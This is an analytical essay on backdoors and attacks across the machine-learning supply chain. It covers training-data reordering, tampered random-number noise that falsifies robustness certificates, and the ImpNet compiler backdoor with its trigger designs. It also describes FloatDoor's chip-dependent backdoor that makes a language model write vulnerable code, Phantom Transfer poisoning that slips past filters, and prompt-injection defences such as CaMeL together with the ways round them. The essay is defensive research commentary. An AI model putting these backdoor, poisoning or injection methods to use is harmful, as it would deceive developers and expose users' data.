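Shumailov and colleagues overstated the point when they described the backdoor as a result of changing only the order of the data, because the attack repeats some images and ignores others. Counting how often the program used each image could expose the attack, but would not reveal reordering or reshuffling.

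Anderson introduced the work in a Light Blue Touchpaper post in April 2021 with a story about a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system. The company collects data representative of the whole population, but starts the training on "ten rich men and ten poor women" so that initialisation bias makes the model sexist. No experiment in the paper tests this, since the data were photographs and news stories, and the team left fairness to future work. When Schneier (2022) reposted the story in *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data*, one reader said he would like to see data like that in the paper.

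The story may well be wrong as stated. Twenty examples at the start of an otherwise normal training run are a much smaller intervention than anything the team tried. The backdoor experiments also ended with the attacker's batches, so no normal training followed that could have undone their effect.

### What the attacker gains

*Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, raises the objection that someone who can change the order of the data can presumably change the data too. The main answer is that reordering is harder to notice, because a developer can compare altered data with the original, but few would think to check the order. One commenter added that some attackers can influence only the order, for example by submitting a harmless-looking code change that fixes the random seed, the starting value for the shuffle,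 "to make training more reproducible".

The seed example is less convincing than it sounds, because a seed selects one random-looking order out of many, and an attacker could try a lot of seeds without finding one that sorts the data by difficulty. The paper's attacks also adjust the order as training goes on, which a fixed seed can't do. Developers will notice the crudest attacks anyway, because the model stops learning. Another commenter pointed out that developers routinely monitor accuracy from batch to batch, and sorted batches would look strange. The backdoor is more worrying because the finished model seems fine.

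Commenters on the same post suggested shuffling with an unpredictable seed or a cryptographic generator. Either method stops an attacker who relies on predicting or choosing the order, but not one who controls the disk or the sampling program. A reader of Schneier's blog proposed training several isolated models in different orders and comparing them, which would take several times as much computation. Shumailov and colleagues wanted developers to be able to show where the randomness used to select their data came from.

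### Randomised smoothing

Two years later the team turned to randomised smoothing, a tool from the robustness literature. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer. If that answer is far more common than any other, a small change to the image cannot overturn it.

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier gives its most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change smaller than the following radius can alter the smoothed answer:

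$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If faulty noise makes the probabilities look like 0.99 and 0.01, the formula gives about 1.16. The operator then believes the prediction is safe against changes almost twice as large as it can withstand.

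The theorem is still correct in that case, but its assumption that the noise is normal is false. Operators rarely check how closely their noise follows a normal distribution. The error matters in practice, because Cohen's group found adversarial examples for 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% at twice the radius.

### Tampering with the noise

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, assumed an attacker who can influence only the noise. Their crude attack replaced the normal distribution with another one. Their covert attack altered the underlying pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), the program that produces random-looking numbers from a seed. They modified PCG64, the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work.

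PCG64 produces 64 random bits at a time, which NumPy converts into a number drawn from a bell curve. NumPy divides the area under the curve into a stack of strips. Eight of the bits choose a strip, one sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the strip. The most effective covert attack changed only the sign bit. Its strongest form made every negative number positive, so the noise could only brighten the image, while its mildest form flipped every fifth negative number. Another version altered the strip bits to pull some of the noise towards zero, where it is less likely to change the classifier's answer. A third altered the 55 position bits and had little effect.

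The team tested the attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, using 10,000 noisy copies of each to estimate the radius. With normal noise, the classifier got 374 of the 500 photographs right. The radius columns cover images that received the same answer with and without the attack.

| Attack | Radius inflated more than 1.5 times | Largest inflation | Still correct, out of 374 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude: Laplace noise (a sharper peak and longer tails) | 9% | 6 times | 282 |
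| Crude: uniform noise | 35% | 14 times | 128 |
| Crude: positive half of the bell curve only | 28% | 76 times | 287 |
| Covert: every negative number made positive | 28% | 81 times | 287 |
| Covert: every fifth negative number made positive | 9% | 18 times | 363 |
| Covert: strip bits altered in every fifth number | 7% | 6 times | 369 |

The abstract gives the 81-fold figure. With $\sigma$ = 0.25, as in these tests, and 10,000 copies, the method can't certify a radius much above 0.8 at the team's confidence level. An 81-fold inflation therefore requires an original radius of about 0.01 or less, which means the classifier was already close to giving a different answer. A false certificate is most misleading for such images, but the figure is a poor guide to the effect on a typical image.

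Some attacks mostly reduced the radius, as Laplace noise did for 80% of images. An attacker might want this too, since an operator who gets a disappointing certificate may spend more computing time trying to improve it, or abandon a correct prediction.

### Which tests detected the tampering

NIST's SP 800-22 is a suite of 15 statistical tests for random bits. Dahiya and colleagues reported that the suite, with default parameters, did not detect their attacks. This holds for the mild versions on short samples, but the attack with the largest inflation, 81-fold, failed ten of the 15 tests when the team ran them on sequences of a million bits. That attack also lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 12 points.

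The mildest sign attack was much harder to detect. Even at a million bits, it clearly failed only the frequency, cumulative sums, and runs tests. The frequency test compares the number of zeros and ones, and the attack passed it in 299 of 1,000 trials, whereas a good generator should pass at least 980. The three tests reliably detected the attack only above 100,000 bits, but NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for them.

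Flipping every fifth negative sign turns a one into a zero in about a tenth of the 64-bit numbers. A million bits contain 15,625 numbers, so zeros outnumber ones by about 3,100, roughly three times the typical chance difference of 1,000. In 100,000 bits, the difference is about 310, close to the 316 that chance alone typically produces.

Tests of the finished noise were better at detecting the attacks. The Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether numbers follow a bell curve, easily caught the mildest sign attack with 5,000 samples but missed the mildest strip attack. The team also ran six tests of this kind 1,000 times each, and every tampered generator fell below the pass mark on all six with samples of 10,000 or fewer. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies uses about 30 million noise values, which gives a defender more than enough for these tests.

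The untampered generator also failed one of the six tests at 100,000 samples, and Dahiya and colleagues considered continuous testing impractical because the NIST suite already takes hours to run. But occasionally checking the finished noise seems like an easy precaution.

### The comparison with cryptography

An objection raised on Gelman's blog also applies here, since an attacker who can rewrite NumPy's generator could probably tamper with the model or the certificate directly. Dahiya and colleagues answered with the precedent of Dual EC, a generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted for a cryptographic standard in the early 2000s. Researchers had raised doubts about it by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its software libraries. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed an NSA programme to covertly weaken encryption standards.

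This shows that capable attackers do target random numbers, though the rewards differ. A backdoored cryptographic generator can expose the messages of everyone who uses it. Someone who falsifies a robustness certificate still has to make an adversarial example and feed it to the victim's model.

Cryptographers mainly need random numbers that an opponent can't predict, while randomised smoothing needs numbers with the right distribution. Honest mistakes can also spoil that distribution. In 2012 Ilya Mironov found that standard ways of generating Laplace noise for privacy protection gave slightly wrong distributions because of how computers round numbers, which broke the privacy guarantee. Machine learning also uses so many random numbers that speed matters, so the designers of Philox, the default generator in the machine learning library PyTorch, weakened a cipher to make it faster.

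### NIST's revision of its tests

Cryptographers had lost confidence in SP 800-22 before the team's attack. Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010), who wrote the current version, had warned that statistical testing cannot replace cryptanalysis, the study of how to break a generator. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, called for NIST to withdraw the document. He noted that NIST no longer used the suite to validate cryptographic generators, and that insecure generators used as examples in the document's appendix pass the tests. One of these generators outputs its entire internal state, so anyone who sees the output can compute the next number.

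Dahiya and colleagues seem to have made a version of this mistake when they called PCG64 "NIST-certified". It passes the tests, but NIST's *Random Number Generation Using DRBGs* (2025) describes the approved designs as based on hash functions and block ciphers, and PCG64 uses neither.

NIST (2022) decided to revise SP 800-22 and, among other changes, reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. Drafting had not started by February 2025, and NIST's *News & Updates* (2026) lists no draft between late June and 22 October 2026. The announced plans don't mention machine learning. They include support for shorter sequences, which would not help against an attack that shows up only in long ones.

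Work on cryptographic randomness has moved faster. In January, NIST (2026) published a comparison of the American and German standards. *Quantum random numbers can pass the tests and still leak clues* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on guidance from the European standards body ETSI, which covers testing quantum random number generators, monitoring them and protecting them against tampering.

Better cryptographic generators would not be enough to protect randomised smoothing, because an attacker could leave the generator alone and tamper with the code that shapes its output into a bell curve. Dahiya and colleagues therefore wanted official tests for the distributions that machine learning uses, and wanted designers of critical systems to treat the shaping code as something their security depends on.

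## Backdoors added by the compiler and the provenance of the whole chain

A developer who has checked the training data, its order and the random numbers still needs a compiler to turn the finished model into code that a processor can run, and the compiler can add a backdoor of its own. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such a compiler in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. When it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds the code for both tricks. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code, and each new version will still pass the backdoor on to the next, so nobody can find it by reading the source of either program.

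Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, applied this idea to machine learning. Anderson was one of the five authors.

### How ImpNet works

A machine learning compiler first represents the model as a computation graph, which shows the mathematical operations and how data flows between them. It then translates the operations into lower-level code that specifies how to use memory and what to run in parallel, and finally into machine code for a particular chip. Along the way it merges and rearranges operations to make the model faster.

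The team modified TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, to add a few operations to the graph. These check each input for a trigger and set a value $b$ to 1 if they find it and 0 if they don't. In effect, the compiled model then outputs

$$(1-b)\,M(x) + b\,y^*$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal answer and $y^*$ is the attacker's. The training data, the weights (the model's learned parameters) and the architecture contain nothing unusual, so audits of them come too early to find the backdoor. Retraining doesn't help either, because the infected compiler adds the check again.

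The trigger is a fixed pattern of repetition. The attacker chooses a string of ones and zeros, and an input matches if any single value appears at every position marked 1 and at none marked 0. One text version uses the word "and", so the trigger is the spacing between the "and"s in an otherwise natural passage. In another, the attacker replaces some spaces with blank braille characters, which look the same but are turned by the tokenizer into markers for unknown text. For images, the team picked a low-contrast patch of 10 by 10 pixels and, in each of the three colour channels, set every pixel either to the patch's average value or one step away from it.

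ImpNet's backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs and left the results on clean inputs unchanged. Clifford and colleagues list average success rates of 93% for BadNets and 45% for the data-ordering attack. ImpNet's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the other two attacks have to train a network to respond to a trigger, while ImpNet only adds an "if" statement.

### How hard the backdoor is to find

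Clifford and colleagues call ImpNet "blackbox-undetectable", meaning that a defender with only black-box access won't find the trigger. This is convincing for images, because each pixel in each channel contributes one bit, for a total of 300 bits, and nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}$ possible patterns.

The text trigger is much weaker. It has seven "and"s spaced one to nine tokens apart, which the team counts as $9^7$ patterns, about 4.8 million or just over 22 bits. Seven "and"s have only six gaps between them, so the real number may be closer to 530,000. A defender who knew the scheme and could test 1,000 inputs a second would get through all 4.8 million in about 80 minutes. The team says only that 22 bits would deter "a casual defender".

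An attacker could easily fix this with a longer passage. Twenty "and"s would give about 60 bits, so the same search would take tens of millions of years. The team searched Wikipedia for the short trigger and found no matches, so even that one is unlikely to turn up by accident.

The team also examined the compiled code of an infected language model with Ghidra, a tool for analysing programs without their source. The overall structure looked the same as in a clean version, but one function of about 12,000 lines had gained around 600, including calls to three new functions with names such as "sliding_window". An attacker who distributes the compiled file could remove those names, and 114 functions in the file already had no meaningful name.

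Clifford and colleagues concluded that finding the backdoor this way is intractable unless the defender already knows the precise attack. That seems right for a defender who has only the infected file. One who could also compile the same model with a clean copy of TVM could compare the outputs and find 600 extra lines, but would first face Thompson's problem of knowing which copy was clean.

A defender could also run the model twice on each input, adding a little random noise the second time. The noise would break the trigger, so two very different answers would be suspicious. This doubles the computation, and the attacker could build error correction into the trigger so that it survives the noise.

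### Who could get into the compiler

The team described three ways in:

- The user downloads a model that someone else has already compiled, as happens whenever an app includes one.
- The user installs a ready-made compiler, or uses a company's compilation service, without checking the source code.
- The attacker writes a useful new component for an existing compiler, such as support for a new chip, and hides the backdoor in it. Automated tools that look for programming errors won't notice, because the code has none.

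The obvious objection, as with the attacks on training order and random numbers, is that an attacker with this much access could do almost anything. Clifford and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that someone distributing a compiled model could just as easily use another kind of backdoor, though ImpNet would be harder to detect. Their main reply is that many people install these tools without checking them. That makes the attack feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone would choose it.

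An incident in December 2022 supports both sides. PyTorch (2022) warned Linux users who had installed its test version between 25 and 30 December to remove it at once, because one component, torchtriton, contained a malicious program. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, explains that the attacker had uploaded a package with the same name to the main public repository for Python software, and the installer fetched it instead of the real one. Torchtriton is a compiler for code that runs on graphics processors. The attacker therefore did get a fake compiler onto developers' machines, but used it to steal information from them and did not tamper with their models.

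### The map of attack points

Clifford and colleagues also mapped the pipeline, marking 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. The table lists some of the attacks they included.

| Stage | Attack | What would have to be inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add examples with a trigger and a false label | The data |
| Sampling | Choose or reorder the batches | The batches as delivered |
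| Architecture | Build the backdoor into the network's design | The design |
| Trained weights | Edit the weights by hand | The weights |
| Quantisation (rounding the weights to save memory) | Plant a backdoor that stays dormant until the rounding | The rounded weights |
| Compilation | Add a check for a trigger, as ImpNet does | The compiler or the code it produces |
| Finished program | Insert code into the compiled file | The compiled file |
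| Operation | Change the weights while the model runs | The running system |

Checking one stage provides little information about later ones. The map also relies on the assumption that a backdoor belongs to a particular stage, which newer attacks make harder to defend.

### Backdoors without a malicious compiler

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used official, unmodified compilers in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Compilers reorder calculations to save time. In the team's tests, this changed a model's outputs by about a millionth at most and changed none of the predictions in the sample.

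An attacker who trains the model can amplify these differences. Chen and colleagues split a network at its first activation layer, where a function such as ReLU sets negative values to zero. They designed a trigger that makes the values there unusually high, then searched for a threshold that the values would exceed only if the input had the trigger and the model had been compiled. Subtracting this threshold makes a tiny rounding difference determine whether the layer outputs zero or a positive number. They then trained the rest of the network to give the attacker's answer only when that output is positive.

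Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, it worked on 97% to 100% of inputs. Further training by the user reduced the success rate to between 5% and 24% on three models, still above the rate for clean models.

The team also reported "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with. They searched for images on which a model's top two answers were so close that compilation changed which came first. They then randomised the less important pixels and checked that the prediction still changed at least 80% of the time. This shows that compilation can change real models' predictions, but "backdoor" seems too strong a word, because the triggers are large and the search starts from images on which the top two answers were already almost tied.

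Different chips also round numbers differently. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, 2026) made image classifiers misread chosen inputs on one device but not on another. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (*FloatDoor*, 2026) extended the idea to language models, without needing a trigger in the input. They trained one small addition to a model to amplify the differences between platforms, and another to change the model's behaviour based on those differences. On a set of difficult programming tasks, the altered model wrote vulnerable code 49% of the time on the target chip, an Nvidia A100, and 16% of the time on an H200. The rate was 12% before they added the malicious behaviour.

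An auditor using an H200 would therefore have missed most of the problem. The attack is also fragile. In a simpler version, in which the model only had to reveal which chip it was running on, removing the smallest 10% of the weights cut the success rate from 100% to below 1%. Calculating with more precise numbers had the same effect but was slower. Loose and colleagues didn't test an attacker who had prepared for these countermeasures.

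In these attacks the compiler and chip are genuine, and the fault is in the model. Proving the compiler authentic would not help, but testing the compiled model on the chip that will run it would expose FloatDoor. That test probably wouldn't expose Chen and colleagues' backdoor, because it still needs a trigger that the tester doesn't know.

### What provenance can prove

Anderson drew a sweeping conclusion from ImpNet. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, the post announcing the paper, he wrote that a trustworthy model requires assured provenance for the model, the compilation tools, the training data and the order of the data: "in short, everything". (Schneier (2022), in *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*, identifies Anderson as the author of the passage.)

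Developers can already provide several kinds of evidence:

- A digital signature shows that someone with a particular cryptographic key approved this exact file.
- A dataset record states where the data came from and who processed it, and can include a digital fingerprint of each file.
- A reproducible build lets several people compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs.
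- A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the libraries and tools in a product.

In the PyTorch incident, the fake torchtriton came from the wrong repository, so checking its fingerprint or signature against the real package's would have exposed it. A company with a software inventory could have found which of its machines were affected.

ImpNet is harder to defend against. Clifford and colleagues point out that a signature shows who had the key, but the user still has to trust that party's whole supply chain. An honest company with an infected compiler would unknowingly sign the backdoored model. A reproducible build would expose a compiler that someone had altered after publication, but not a backdoor that a contributor had hidden in the source, because every build would include it. It would also fail to detect Thompson's attack if everyone started from the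 same infected compiler.

One reader of Schneier's blog objected that nobody can secure "everything", since attacks can start as low as the physics of the chip. Anderson doesn't say in his post which links to check first, which a developer with a limited budget needs to know. The paper is a little more practical, advising users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify, even if this makes the models slower.

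### Poisoned data that passes inspection

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, give strong evidence that inspecting data is not a good substitute for knowing its history. They told a language model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 ordinary prompts concisely. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. A typical remaining answer explains an API as "A software intermediary." They trained other models on these remaining answers.

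The trained models picked up the preference anyway. GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourite figure, although the team had also removed a random tenth of the data. The team then told another model exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, and had it filter the data, but GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of answers. When a model reworded every answer in the data instead, the figure was 60%. No filter in the main tests caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as the false alarm rate on clean data.

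The attack survived eleven defences, though some weakened it. Rewording reduced GPT-4.1's preference for Stalin from 33% to 8%. The team admitted in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a post about the work, that "we don't actually know what the poison is".

However, the attacker needs a lot of control. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, so a few bad files in a large collection would probably do little. The team did not test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. Asking the finished models directly about their preferences raised suspicions in every test of the simple attack, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model, but worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a mention of Reagan.

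Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the dataset and the trained model. A truthful record of the instructions that produced the answers would have revealed this attack immediately. But a malicious supplier would leave those instructions out, and a signature on the record would prove only who supplied it.

### Defences built around the model

Engineers can limit what a model is able to do even if nobody can be sure what it has learned or will read. Anderson's former student Ilia Shumailov has worked on this for agents, language models that use tools such as email and web browsers. Prompt injection is a serious threat to agents because they can act on what they read. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a system that separates the user's instructions from everything else the agent reads.

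CaMeL uses two language models. The planner writes a program to carry out the user's request, without access to any outside material. The other model reads emails, documents and web pages, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and can apply security rules before each action. If a user asks the system to email a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, instructions hidden in the notes might distort the summary but can't add a second email, because the planner finished the program before the system opened the notes. This restores some of the boundary between code and data that Anderson thought machine learning had blurred.

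The design reduces flexibility, since the planner has to anticipate whatever might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that look at a screen and click. Shumailov and two others who wrote ImpNet also worked on this paper. According to the abstract, the system retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt, the protected system solved 28% of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved.

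The guarantee also leaves a gap that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If the planner writes "if there is a cookie banner, close it", an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie banner. The agent follows its program exactly and clicks the advertisement. The team tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to check, but versions of the attack got past both.

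Connecting protected agents can create new security gaps. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents. One read a database and passed its contents to a coordinating agent, which included a summary in its instructions to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as trusted and emailed job applicants' details to the attacker. The team's fix sends instructions and data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the fix. The fix made the agents somewhat less useful, though the strongest models lost little.

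CaMeL also needs a capable planner. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models, most of them small, and found that the programs these models wrote for CaMeL failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that run shell commands and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. This finding applies only to that adaptation of CaMeL, but a shell command, like a mouse click, can do so many things that it is hard to write a rule for it.

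CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the planner has not been compromised. A backdoor like FloatDoor's in the planner would work without malicious text, so keeping untrusted material away from the planner would not stop it.
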